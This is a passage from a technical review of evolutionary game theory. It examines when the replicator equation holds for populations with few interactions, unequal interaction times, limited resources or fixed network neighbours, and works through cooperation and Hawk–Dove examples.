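Each pair has two players, so an individual plays 2s/N games per round on average. In a population of 100, the ten pairs that restore the usual result in Harmony give an average of 0.2 games per individual, and the 100 pairs that the stag hunt needs give two. Roca and colleagues repeated the Harmony calculation with 10, 100 and 1,000 individuals, and the regime changed at about two or three pairs each time. The number of games per individual at the change therefore falls as the population grows, to about 0.005 at N = 1,000. This works with so few games per individual because the chance that a cooperator reproduces depends on the total payoffs of the two types, and a total over many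 games is reliable even if most individuals have not played.

At most 2s individuals can reproduce in each round, so the result might just be another effect of a very small population. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving everyone some fitness regardless of the game, so that all 100 individuals could reproduce. When this background fitness was a tenth of the fitness from the game, the stag hunt results barely changed. When the two were about equal, the shift in the boundary was smaller but still clear. When the background fitness was ten or more times larger, the outcome was close to random because the game hardly influenced who reproduced.

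The algebra for s = 1 suggests how to interpret these results. Let f be the total background fitness in a round. A large population then behaves as if it played an ordinary game in which each payoff had been divided by all the fitness in that round:

R/(f + 2R), S/(f + S + T), T/(f + S + T) and P/(f + 2P).

With no background, R and P both become one half, whatever their original values. With f = 1, the stag hunt in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, with values of 0.33, 0.006, 0.44 and 0.14. With f = 10 it is a stag hunt again, with its boundary at 66%, and with f = 100 the boundary is at 50%, close to the original 49%. This agrees with what Woelfing and Traulsen found, because a large background makes selection weak and reproduction nearly linear in payoff. This result answers the objection, but it also shows that the effect depends on strong selection.

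It also depends on everyone's payoff returning to zero after each birth. In this model an individual lives through about N births and plays about 2s games in its lifetime, but only the games since the last birth count. If individuals kept their payoffs, then even at s = 1 and N = 100 the competition would depend on roughly 100 games at a time instead of one. An animal that stores food or energy is closer to this case.

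To support fast selection, Roca and colleagues cite populations that evolved within a few generations, for example under strong predation or captive breeding. This is weak evidence for a small s, because an animal can have thousands of encounters within one generation. A small s is more plausible in their other application, social learning, because a person may change behaviour after one or two encounters.

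Playing few games does not always hurt cooperation, either. In their review, Roca and colleagues describe a result by the economists Robson and Vega-Redondo, in which everyone plays exactly one game per round and the population ends up hunting stags. Miękisz found the same for large populations with rare random switches, as described in the previous section. When everyone plays, two stag hunters who happen to meet earn more than anyone hunting hares, and others copy them. This can't happen when only one pair plays, because two stag hunters who meet then have no hare hunters to outearn.

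The review also describes a simulation of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Each of 1,000 agents offered others the minimum it would itself accept. After every s games, a slightly altered copy of the richest agent replaced the poorest one. The average minimum rose to around 40% of the sum, even when all the agents initially accepted anything. But this replacement rule copies only the richest agent and removes only the poorest, which gives luck an unusually large influence, and it does not lead to the replicator equation. The simulation shows that payoff noise can sustain costly behaviour, but not that it does so under ordinary selection.

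### Competing with the partner one has just played

At s = 1 in Roca and colleagues' model, the two individuals who play are also the two who compete to reproduce. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* examines this overlap separately, in a large population where everyone has M partners. Suppose that one of the M is always the individual's rival and the others are random. When a cooperator and a defector compete, the cooperator has received S from that game and the defector T. The difference between their average payoffs becomes

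[(M − 1)(u − v) + S − T]/M.

With one partner each, only S − T remains, so every game reduces to a direct contest between the two strategies, as it does at s = 1. With many partners, the extra term vanishes, leaving the ordinary u − v. In the donation game, the formula gives the same deficit as the previous section, c + b/M.

When a game has a stable mixture of strategies or a boundary between two outcomes, that equilibrium can disappear if individuals have few partners. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2.5, the replicator equation predicts 29% cooperators, but if rivals always play each other, cooperators survive only with seven or more partners. In the stag hunt where a hare is worth half a stag, the boundary moves from 50% to 67% with four partners. With two partners it disappears, and stag hunting dies out from any starting mix.

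This also changes which outcome a finite population favours in the long run. In one set of simulations, 100 individuals had four partners each and copied whoever had the higher payoff, except for mistakes about once in a thousand times. When individuals chose their rivals independently of their partners, the population spent nearly all its time hunting stags if a hare was worth less than half a stag. When rivals always played each other, a hare had to be worth less than a quarter of a stag for this to happen, and if it was worth between a quarter and a half, the population divided its time equally between hunting stags and hunting hares.

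These results apply to populations in which everyone's partners are completely reshuffled at every step, so they do not depend on lasting neighbours. They would matter for people who imitate the person they have just dealt with, or for animals that fight over a site where both are trying to breed.

### Learners who try both actions

Under all the rules above, individuals copy others or replace them. An individual can instead learn by trying each action a few times. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) analyses this kind of learning in a large population with random matching. From time to time, an individual tests cooperation and defection equally often, each time against a new partner, and adopts the action with the higher average payoff.

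If each learner tests each action once, everyone ends up defecting. Cooperation looks better only if the learner met a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. If a share x of the population cooperates, this has probability x(1−x), which is less than x, so the share of cooperators shrinks. When half the population cooperates, cooperation looks better in a quarter of comparisons, as at the start of this section.

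The result changes when learners test each action twice, with b = 3 and c = 1. A learner who meets one cooperator in its two cooperative trials earns 2 − 1 = 1 in total, which beats the 0 it gets from defecting against two defectors. When cooperators are rare, the chance of this is about twice their share x, so cooperation grows. It levels off at 28.2% from any start that contains both types. Cooperators still earn less than defectors on average, and assortment is still zero. Cooperation survives because defectors keep testing it and some happen to meet a cooperator when they do.

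Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the stable share of cooperators lies between 28% and 50% for any number of tests above one, provided that defection is not too tempting. In the donation game, this means the benefit b must exceed the cost c multiplied by the number of tests of each action. The share is 33.2% for three tests, 41% for ten and 47.2% for a hundred, but a hundred tests require a benefit more than a hundred times the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, four tests are too many, because one cooperative partner no longer makes up for three defectors. A small number of cooperators then dies out, and with enough tests defection takes over from any starting point. Cooperation therefore depends on learners testing each action more than once, but not so often that they learn the true average payoffs.

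The authors compare this with Mengel's survey of 29 laboratory sessions, drawn from 16 papers, in which strangers played a prisoner's dilemma once. On average 37% of players cooperated, a little above the 24% to 33% that the model allows for two or three tests. As the authors predict, cooperation fell as the loss from meeting a defector grew, and did not depend on the gain from exploiting a cooperator. The agreement in level is weaker than it looks, because in at least half of the sessions the loss from being exploited was at least as large as the gain from mutual cooperation, and in that range the model predicts no cooperation if learners break ties at random. The authors note that concern for others, or mistakes when payoffs are close, could also explain the average, although they consider these theories less consistent with how cooperation varied with the payoffs.

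### Judging a given population

To decide whether the replicator equation suits a population whose members have few interactions, a modeller should first count the interactions between one change of strategy and the next, including only those whose payoffs still influence the change. That may be hundreds of encounters for a forager that lives on stored food, but only one for a person who remembers just the last deal. What to count also depends on the update rule. If everyone competes to reproduce in proportion to payoff, as in the Moran process, the relevant count is the number of games in the whole population between births, and 100 were enough even in the slowest of Roca and colleagues' examples. If individuals compare their own scores, it is the number of games each of them has played.

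The next step is to compare the noise with the payoff difference. In the donation game, the payoff from one game has a standard deviation of b√(x(1−x)), or 1.5 when b = 3 and half the population cooperates. The difference between two individuals' average scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 after one game and about 0.5 after 18 games, while the true difference is 1. This comparison is not enough in games with a mixture or a boundary, because the true difference is zero at the resting point and noise exceeds it however many games individuals play. For these games, the modeller should recalculate the resting point with the actual number of games, as in the snowdrift table above.

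Noise of any size is harmless if the update is linear, so the modeller also needs to know how sharply individuals respond to payoff differences. For the Fermi rule, a useful figure is w times the largest possible payoff difference between two individuals. In the snowdrift game with one game per individual, that difference is 2.5. The stable mixture is about one percentage point away from the predicted 80% when the product is 1, and seven points away when it is 2.5. If the product is well below 1, one game per individual is enough.

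A favourable result may not hold in two cases. If individuals usually compete with the partners they have just played, the modeller should use the formula with S − T, unless each individual has dozens of partners. If individuals test both actions themselves instead of copying others, the replicator equation does not describe the process. Two or three trials of each action can then keep more than a quarter of the population cooperating in a game where the equation predicts no cooperation.

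## Checking whether time or resources limit interactions

An individual that is busy with one partner cannot meet another. If all interactions last equally long, this does not affect who is paired with whom. But if some pairs stay together longer than others, those pairs accumulate, and at any moment the population contains more of them than random pairing alone would produce. A population can therefore be well mixed in how individuals meet even though they spend more time with some partners than random pairing would predict.

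### Who is paired with whom

*Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* (Křivan and Cressman, 2017) describes a game with one table for the usual payoffs and another for the average duration of each kind of pair. Pairs split at random, at a rate of one divided by their average duration, and their members immediately find new partners at random. Eventually, each kind of pair forms as fast as it splits.

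In a hypothetical population of 1,200, half of them cooperators, pairs of cooperators stay together for four rounds on average and all other pairs for one.

| Pair | Current pairs | Pairs that split each round | Current pairs if all lasted equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| One of each | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Two defectors | 200 | 200 | 150 |

The splits in one round release 300 cooperators and 600 defectors. Random pairing then forms 50 pairs of cooperators, 200 mixed pairs and 200 pairs of defectors. These are the same numbers that split, so the table does not change. In general, the number of cooperating pairs that split per round, times the number of defecting pairs that split, equals a quarter of the square of the number of mixed pairs that split. This is the Hardy–Weinberg relation from genetics, but it applies only to the pairs that are forming and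 not to all existing pairs.

Cooperators make up half of this population. Two thirds of cooperators' partners cooperate, compared with one third of defectors' partners, so the assortment is one third. An observer who recorded only new meetings would miss this, because both types meet a cooperator in one third of them.

The assortment depends on the durations only through the ratio

h = (duration of cooperating pairs × duration of defecting pairs)/(duration of mixed pairs)².

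Assortment equals (z − 1)/(z + 1), where z = √(1 + 4(h − 1)x(1 − x)). When h = 1, assortment is zero even if the durations differ. For example, if cooperating pairs last four rounds, mixed pairs two and defecting pairs one, partners are distributed as in an ordinary well-mixed population. When mixed pairs last longest, assortment is negative. A modeller who can measure how long each of the three kinds of pair lasts can therefore calculate h before deciding whether the durations matter.

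### Leaving bad partners

Interactions can differ in duration because individuals leave partners they do not like. Křivan and Cressman analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which pairs play the donation game each round. Everyone does better with a cooperator than with a defector, so an individual that can opt out should leave a defector after one round and stay with a cooperator as long as possible. Two cooperators then stay together for τ rounds on average, and all other pairs last one round.

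At x = 1/2 the assortment follows directly from the pair relation. Each mixed pair uses one individual of each type, so with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors there must be as many cooperating pairs as defecting pairs. Call this number n and the number of mixed pairs m. Then (n/τ) × n = m²/4, so n = m√τ/2. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 2n/(2n + m) = √τ/(√τ + 1), and a defector's partner cooperates with probability m/(2n + m) = 1/(√τ + 1). The assortment is the difference,

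(√τ − 1)/(√τ + 1).

Cooperators earn more than defectors when b × assortment exceeds c, which here requires τ to exceed ((b + c)/(b − c))². With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 4. At four rounds, as in the population of 1,200, cooperators earn 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 per round and defectors earn 3 × 1/3 = 1. At nine rounds, assortment is one half, and cooperators earn 1.25 and defectors 0.75. The threshold rises steeply as b/c falls, reaching 9 rounds when b = 2c and 25 when b = 1.5c.

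Assortment is highest at x = 1/2, so cooperators can do better than defectors at other shares only if they can do so there. Above the threshold, they do better over a range of shares around one half. The table gives this range for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Average rounds for two cooperators (τ) | Assortment at x = 1/2 | Cooperators spread from above | Population settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | never | 0% cooperators |
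| 5 | 0.38 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Full cooperation never lasts in this model, however long cooperators stay together. A lone defector in a cooperative population loses its partner after every round but immediately finds another cooperator, so it earns 3 per round while the cooperators earn 2. Defectors spread until they are common enough to meet each other often.

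A population of defectors, however, is always stable. A lone cooperator has no other cooperator to stay with, so it loses 1 each round and gets nothing back. Cooperators benefit from long partnerships only after they have found each other, and the number of cooperator pairs falls with the square of the cooperators' share. With 1% cooperators and τ = 10, assortment is 0.08, far below the one third they need. Opting out can therefore maintain cooperation but cannot start it from a few individuals. Křivan and Cressman note that Zhang and colleagues had found the same mixture in 2016 and related it to experiments in which players could leave their partners.

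The result also depends on who can end a partnership. In the opting-out game, either partner can end it. Křivan and Cressman also consider pairs that separate only if both partners want to, so that only two defectors part early. A defector can then keep a cooperator as a partner, so h falls below 1, assortment becomes negative, and defection is the only stable outcome.

They also give a second threshold, τ > (b + c)/(b − c), which is 2 instead of 4 in the example. It comes from defining fitness as the average payoff of an interaction divided by its average duration, with both averages taken over the pairs that exist at one moment. Long partnerships are already over-represented among those pairs, so dividing by duration counts their length twice. The two definitions agree if the averages are taken over interactions as they begin. In the population of 1,200, a cooperator's new partnership brings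 8 with probability one third and −1 otherwise, an average of 2, and lasts two rounds on average. That is again 1 per round, the same as defectors earn, so 4 is the correct threshold.

### Long fights

Duration matters for contests too, because an animal in a long fight misses other opportunities. In the Hawk–Dove game, two individuals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while Doves share with each other and give way to Hawks. Let V be half the resource's value and C the cost of a fight to each fighter. When C is less than V, the usual prediction is that everybody becomes a Hawk, because even Hawks that fight each other gain on average.

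Křivan and Cressman let a fight between two Hawks last longer than the other contests. If C is less than V, a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves then exists when fights last more than

3 − C/V + 2√(1 − C/V)

times as long as other contests. For a resource worth 4 and a cost of 1 (V = 2, C = 1), the threshold is about 3.9. Even when fighting costs nothing but time, it is 5.

With fights ten times as long as other contests, and the same V and C, the mixture contains 22% Hawks. These Hawks spend 57% of their time fighting each other, which returns 0.1 per unit of time, while a Hawk facing a Dove gains 4. An all-Hawk population also remains stable, because a lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing. But Hawks take over only if Doves make up less than 1% of the population, so the mixture is the likely outcome.

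When the cost of a fight (C) exceeds the value of the resource (V), the replicator equation already predicts a mixture of Hawks and Doves. Longer fights reduce the share of Hawks. With V = 1 and C = 2, half the population are Hawks if all contests last equally long. Shorter fights also reduce that share, to 38% when fights are almost instantaneous, because Hawks then have many costly fights in the time one contest with a Dove takes.

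Křivan and Cressman mention a field study of 50 contests between male red deer, 14 of which ended in a fight. Some stags roared at each other first, some walked in parallel, and some did neither. These differences support the assumption that contests vary in length, but they do not show that fights last four or five times as long as other contests.

Injury and exhaustion can also be measured in time. In *The asymmetric Hawk-Dove game with costs measured as time lost* (2022), Křivan and Cressman set the cost C to zero and instead make Hawks rest after a fight, with separate resting times for winners and losers, because wounds and meals are hard to express in the same units. At their equilibrium, resting has the same effect as lengthening the fight by the average of the two resting times. By the formula above, Hawks and Doves can therefore coexist only if a fight plus the average rest lasts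 more than five times as long as other contests. They also find a case, absent from the usual game, in which the population can end up with only Hawks or with only Doves. A lone Hawk among Doves wins every contest while a Dove wins half, but the Hawk still earns less per unit of time if its contests last more than twice as long as those between Doves.

### Time spent looking for a partner

The models so far assume that individuals find a new partner instantly. Křivan, Galanthay and Cressman (2018) drop this assumption in *Beyond replicator dynamics*. In their model, any two single individuals meet at a constant rate, so the number of singles depends on population density and on how long pairs last. The relation between the pair types stays the same.

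If all interactions last equally long and being single is equally good or bad for both types, the resting point does not change either. If singles of the two types fare differently, the resting point depends on population size, which the replicator equation ignores. In one example from Křivan and colleagues, with V = 1 and C = 2, single Hawks lose 1 per unit of time and single Doves lose 0.5. If every pair of singles meets at a rate of 1 and each contest lasts one unit of time, their formula gives 47% Hawks in a population of 100 and 41% in a population of ten, compared with the usual 50%.

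Search time changes the opting-out game more. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, two cooperators stay together for ten rounds and singles earn nothing. In a population of cooperators, each individual searches, earns 2 in each of ten rounds and then searches again. A lone defector searches, earns 3 in a single round and then searches again. If a search takes one round on average, cooperators earn 20/11, or about 1.8 per round, and the defector earns 3/2, or 1.5, so defectors can no longer invade. They can invade if a search takes less than about 0.6 rounds, and they always can when pairing is instant.

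As searches become very long, two cooperators need to stay together for only b/(b − c) rounds, or 1.5 in this example, to keep defectors out. This is equivalent to the usual condition for cooperation through direct reciprocity, that the chance of another round must exceed c/b.

Whether defectors can invade a population of cooperators therefore depends on density. If any two singles meet at a rate of 0.1 per round, a search takes about one round in a population of 100 cooperators and 0.3 rounds in a population of 1,000. Defectors can invade only if the population exceeds about 300. A population of defectors is stable at any density, because a lone cooperator still loses 1 each time it finds a partner.

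The same comparison works for any game with fixed durations. A strategy that everyone uses can resist a rare alternative if it earns more per unit of time, averaged over a full cycle of searching and interacting. When strategies are mixed, the comparison has to use their frequencies among individuals free to interact, which can differ from their frequencies in the whole population. In the population of 1,200, cooperators were half of all individuals but only a third of those looking for a partner.

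With two strategies, a mixture is evolutionarily stable, meaning it resists every rare alternative, if and only if it is a stable resting point of the replicator equation. This equivalence can fail with more strategies. *Example for a dynamically unstable ESS and a periodic orbit* describes a time-constrained game in which an evolutionarily stable strategy is dynamically unstable and the strategies' shares can cycle. A modeller with three or more strategies should therefore simulate the dynamics instead of relying on a test against rare alternatives.

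All these results also assume that the pairs settle long before the shares of the strategies change. If cooperating pairs last a hundred rounds, the pairing takes hundreds of rounds to settle, and individuals must live or keep their strategy for much longer than that. Křivan and colleagues dropped this assumption in a Hawk–Dove model where individuals can die while paired and newborns start out single. The mixture of Hawks and Doves that is stable when pairs settle quickly can disappear when pairing and strategy shares change at similar speeds, and Doves then die out.

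Recent work still has to argue for modelling pairs explicitly. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (2026), a study of the delay between incurring a cost and raising offspring, notes that a fixed interaction rate per individual treats individuals as independent, although every round takes two players.

### Time limits on a network

In the opting-out game, individuals that separate can choose new partners from the whole population. Broom and Křivan (2020), in *Two-strategy games with time constraints on regular graphs*, put the same games on a large network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Each individual plays one game at a time, so two neighbours can start a game only if both are free. After a game, an individual has to find its next partner among the same k neighbours. Individuals cooperate with some probability, and Broom and Křivan look for the probabilities at which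 a mutant with a slightly different probability cannot spread.

They compare two update rules. Birth–death updating is the Moran process, except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. With 50 neighbours, both rules give nearly the same results as the well-mixed model. With fewer neighbours, a partly cooperative population is stable at smaller values of τ and has a larger share of cooperators. Both effects are much stronger under death–birth updating. A population of only defectors is stable in every case.

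Broom and Křivan attribute the difference between the rules to who competes with whom. Under birth–death updating, a parent may have been playing with the neighbour that its offspring replaces, however many neighbours it has. Under death–birth updating, the rivals for an empty place are neighbours of the dead individual but not of each other, so their payoffs do not come from games between them. When all games last equally long and selection is weak, death–birth updating favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k. Broom and Křivan's values of b = 2 and c = 1 fail this condition with four neighbours, but long partnerships between cooperators compensate for this.

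Individuals with fewer neighbours also spend longer searching, because the rate at which two free neighbours meet was the same for every k. By Broom and Křivan's formula, if all games last one unit of time, individuals are busy 87% of the time with 50 neighbours and 63% with four. The previous calculation shows that longer searches help cooperators even without a network, so part of the benefit of having few neighbours may come from longer searches and not from the network. Varying k while holding the search time constant would separate the two effects.

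The Hawk–Dove results fit this reading under birth–death updating. With V = 2 and C = 1, a mixture of Hawks and Doves becomes possible when fights last about 3.9 times as long as other contests if pairing is instant, 4.5 times with 50 neighbours and 5.6 times with four. An individual that would otherwise be searching loses less by being stuck in a fight. Under death–birth updating with four neighbours, the network has a separate effect. Doves can invade a population of Hawks once fights are long enough, which is never possible in the well-mixed model.

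*Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) also puts games of different lengths on a network, but a random variable sets the duration of each game, and every individual plays all its neighbours at each time step. Long games therefore change what individuals earn without preventing them from meeting others. This model suits organisms that can interact with several neighbours at once, such as cells that exchange chemicals, better than animals that have one partner at a time.

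### When partners run out of resources

Scarce resources can change the payoffs themselves. In a payoff table, a defector gains the same amount from every cooperator, but a real defector cannot take resources that its partner does not have.

Requejo and Camacho (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations*, simulated individuals that store a resource, receive more of it from the environment at random, and split in two when their store exceeds a limit. Defectors pay a cost to steal up to a fixed amount from a random partner, and cooperators never steal. Individuals have no memory, cannot recognise each other and have no fixed neighbours. If everyone is well supplied, their interaction is the donation game with a constant subtracted from all payoffs. The benefit, b, is the amount a theft takes, and the cost of cooperating, c, is the net gain a cooperator gives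 up by not stealing.

When resources are limited, stealing makes the victims poorer. If defectors become common, there is little left to steal from cooperators, and defectors on average lose more by stealing than they gain. Defectors then decline and cooperators recover. If deaths are rare, the population settles where the average gain from stealing equals the average loss. At that point c is zero, so neither type has an advantage. Cooperators survive only for this reason, since assortment is zero throughout.

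Requejo and Camacho give a rough formula for the share of cooperators at which this happens:

x = cost of stealing/(maximum theft − (maximum theft)²/(2 × splitting limit)).

If individuals split in two at 1,000 units of resource and a defector uses 300 units to steal up to 600, the formula gives 300/420, or 71% cooperators. With payoffs fixed at their maximum, the replicator equation would give none, because a defector would gain a net 300 units from every theft. In the simulations, the final mixture did not depend on the starting share of cooperators or on the total supply of the resource. The formula matched the simulated pattern only approximately, because it assumes that the average amount stolen rises in proportion to the share of cooperators. In small populations, chance sometimes eliminated one of the types.

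*Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) then simplifies the model so that each individual holds either one unit of the resource or none. An attacking defector loses its own unit with a fixed probability. If this probability is 0.7, cooperators die out when a defector that holds a unit makes one attack per average lifetime but survive when it makes ten. More attacks help cooperators because defectors also attack each other, and a defector that has lost its unit can't attack.

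This holds when the resource limits only reproduction. If individuals also die when they run out of it, the outcome depends mostly on the cost of an attack. Defectors take over when the cost is below 0.62, cooperators take over when it is above 0.72, and both can persist in between.

In these models a richer environment supports a larger population with the same mixture, since each individual's supply stays the same. Scarcity matters if something else, such as space, fixes the population's size. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) analyses this case. The outcome depends on how many attacks a defector holding a unit makes in the time an individual takes to receive one unit from the environment. With an average cost of 0.5 per attack, cooperators die out if this number is below 7.58 and coexist with defectors if it is higher. The threshold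 is roughly one divided by the cube of the cost, which gives 8 here. Cutting the supply raises the number of attacks, so it can let cooperators persist where they would otherwise die out.

Requejo and Camacho suggest testing this in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a microbial culture at a steady size while the experimenter controls its nutrients. A modeller of an existing population can check whether the gain from defecting falls as defectors become more common. If it does, a fixed payoff table will overstate how well defectors do.

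The models do not apply to every kind of cooperation. Their cooperators only refrain from stealing, so they give up only what they could have stolen, and that amount shrinks when everyone is poor. A cooperator that helps a partner by giving up its own resources still loses those resources in a shortage.

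## Checking whether individuals keep the same neighbours

In most of the models so far, an individual can draw its next partner from the whole population, but many organisms can't. A plant competes with the plants next to it, and a person may deal with the same few colleagues for years. Research on games between fixed neighbours goes back to Nowak and May (1992), who placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Each individual played a prisoner's dilemma with those around it, then copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher than it had. Defectors would have taken over a well-mixed population, but Roca and colleagues recount that cooperators on the grid formed clusters and survived over much of the range of payoffs.

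For example, let R = 1 and S = P = 0, and suppose each individual has eight neighbours and copies the highest scorer among itself and those neighbours. A straight boundary separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the boundary has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5, while a defector on the boundary has three and scores 3T. If T is below 5/3, the boundary defectors copy the cooperators next to them, and the cooperators' block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the boundary does not move, because the boundary cooperators copy the cooperators behind them, who score 8. In a well-mixed population, cooperators lose at any T above 1.

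Fixed neighbours keep individuals of the same type together, which helps cooperators. They also make individuals compete with others who live close by, which can cancel that help. The net effect depends on the update rule.

### Who replaces whom

As long as individuals act on average payoffs, the update rule in a single large well-mixed population affects only how fast the strategies' shares change, but on a network it can also determine which strategy wins. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) compares four update rules on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) adds two more, in which payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. The last column of the table gives the condition under which selection favours cooperators in the donation game, for a large network and weak selection.

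| Update rule | One step | Selection favours cooperators if |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A random individual keeps its strategy or takes a neighbour's, in proportion to the fitness of each | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth–death | An individual reproduces in proportion to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | never |
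| Pairwise comparison | A random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the payoff difference | never |
| Birth–death, payoff affects survival | A random individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a neighbour, more often one with low fitness | b/c > k |
| Death–birth, payoff affects survival | Individuals with low fitness die more often, and a random neighbour fills the place | never |

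Authors use different names for the same update rule. Roca and colleagues use "death–birth" for the rule in which the individual's own strategy also competes, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call "imitation". Comparing results therefore requires checking how each paper describes its rule.

### How neighbours come to resemble each other

Even a small network has too many possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors to follow one by one, so Ohtsuki and Nowak use pair approximation. They track the cooperators' share x and how often each type has a cooperator as its neighbour. They assume that, once an individual's type is known, the type of one neighbour gives no further information about the types of the others. The approximation is exact on an infinite tree, which has no loops, and close to exact on a large random network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, because short loops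 are rare there.

When selection is weak, the make-up of neighbourhoods changes much faster than the overall shares. Every replacement alters a neighbourhood, whatever the payoffs, but payoffs shift x only slightly at each step. The make-up of neighbourhoods can therefore settle while x stays almost constant.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, calculate where they settle, and counting links between cooperators gives the same answer. When a cooperator takes the place of a defector, it gains one link to its parent, which is also a cooperator. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours is a cooperator with probability q, the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. The number of links between cooperators rises by 1 + (k − 1)q. When a defector takes the place of a cooperator, its parent is a defector, and the other k − 1 neighbours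 are cooperators with probability p, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates. The number of links between cooperators falls by (k − 1)p. Without selection the two events are equally common, so the gains and losses balance when

1 + (k − 1)q = (k − 1)p.

The assortment p − q is therefore 1/(k − 1), whatever the share of cooperators. With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. The opting-out game in the previous section reached the same assortment when two cooperators stayed together for four rounds. Here neighbours resemble each other only because offspring stay near their parents, since nobody chooses or leaves a partner.

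When cooperators are rare, assortment on a network stays at 1/(k − 1), because a cooperator's neighbours are often its relatives. In the opting-out game it fell towards zero, so a few cooperators could never spread.

### The replicator equation on graphs

From these neighbourhoods, Ohtsuki and Nowak derived an equation for x and found that it is again a replicator equation, but with altered payoffs. A quantity m, which describes competition between neighbours, is added to S and subtracted from T. R and P stay the same, because a contest between two individuals of the same type cannot change the shares. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, writes m out for each rule. For death–birth updating it is

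m = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],

for imitation it is

m = [(k + 3)R + 3S − 3T − (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)],

and for birth–death updating and pairwise comparison it is

m = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).

All three require each individual to have at least three neighbours. The difference R − P is how much more a cooperator earns against another cooperator than a defector earns against another defector, and S − T is the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's when the two meet. Death–birth updating gives R − P a weight k + 1 times as large as S − T, while birth–death updating weights them equally. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game has the same outcome on the network as in a well-mixed population.

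In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0. With three neighbours and death–birth updating, m = (16 − 1 − 5)/4 = 2.5, which raises S to 1.5 and lowers T to 2.5. Cooperating then gives the higher payoff against both a defector (1.5 instead of 0) and a cooperator (4 instead of 2.5), so cooperators take over from any starting mix of the two strategies.

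In the donation game, the cooperators' advantage u − v equals m − c, whatever the share of cooperators. The table lists this advantage for b = 5 and c = 1.

| Neighbours (k) | Death–birth | Imitation | Birth–death or pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.29 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.42 | −1.67 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Well-mixed | −1 | −1 | −1 |

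For death–birth updating, m − c simplifies to k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], which is positive exactly when b/c > k. As k grows, all three columns approach −c, the cooperators' deficit in a well-mixed population. If each individual has a hundred neighbours, treating a large population as a complete graph would lose almost no accuracy.

The table shows which way the population moves but not how fast, because the equation leaves out a factor that depends on k. If individuals add up the payoffs from all their neighbours, the formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues put the change in x in one generation of death–birth updating at

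w·x(1 − x)(b − kc)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

When w = 0.01 and half the population cooperates, the cooperators' share rises by 0.25 percentage points per generation if each individual has three neighbours and falls by 1.1 points if each has ten.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, u − v depends on x, and the network can produce outcomes that are impossible in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. Ohtsuki and Nowak give one example with three neighbours in which cooperators and defectors each settle at half the population, and another in which cooperators take over if they start at more than 5/7 of the population.

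### Why the threshold is k

Under death–birth updating, cooperators spread when b/c > k. Assortment alone would predict that they spread when b × assortment exceeds c, which here means b/c > k − 1. The two thresholds differ because the actual one also depends on which individuals compete with each other.

When an individual dies, suppose that a cooperator and a defector next to the vacancy compete for it. The dead individual was a neighbour of both, so it gave both the same. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and because assortment is 1/(k − 1), the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector has. It therefore receives one extra benefit b. It also pays c to each of its k neighbours. The cooperator's advantage is

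b − kc,

so it is more likely to win the place if b/c > k.

With b = 5, c = 1 and five neighbours, cooperators earn on average 0.25 more per game than defectors, since 5 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.25. Yet they do not spread, because rivals for the same place share a neighbour, so one of their five games cannot favour either of them. Comparing average payoffs across a real population like this would wrongly suggest that cooperation is increasing.

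Under pairwise comparison, the two competitors are neighbours. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, which gives it an extra b. But the defector receives b from the cooperator and gives nothing back. These benefits cancel, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. Birth–death updating has the same effect, because offspring replace a neighbour of their parent.

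Under imitation, the updating individual also competes to keep its own strategy. Allen and Nowak show that a cooperator then competes with individuals two steps away, weighted by k, and with its direct neighbours, weighted by 2. Its advantage is b − kc over the first group and −kc over the second. The weighted sum, k(b − kc) − 2kc, is positive if b/c > k + 2.

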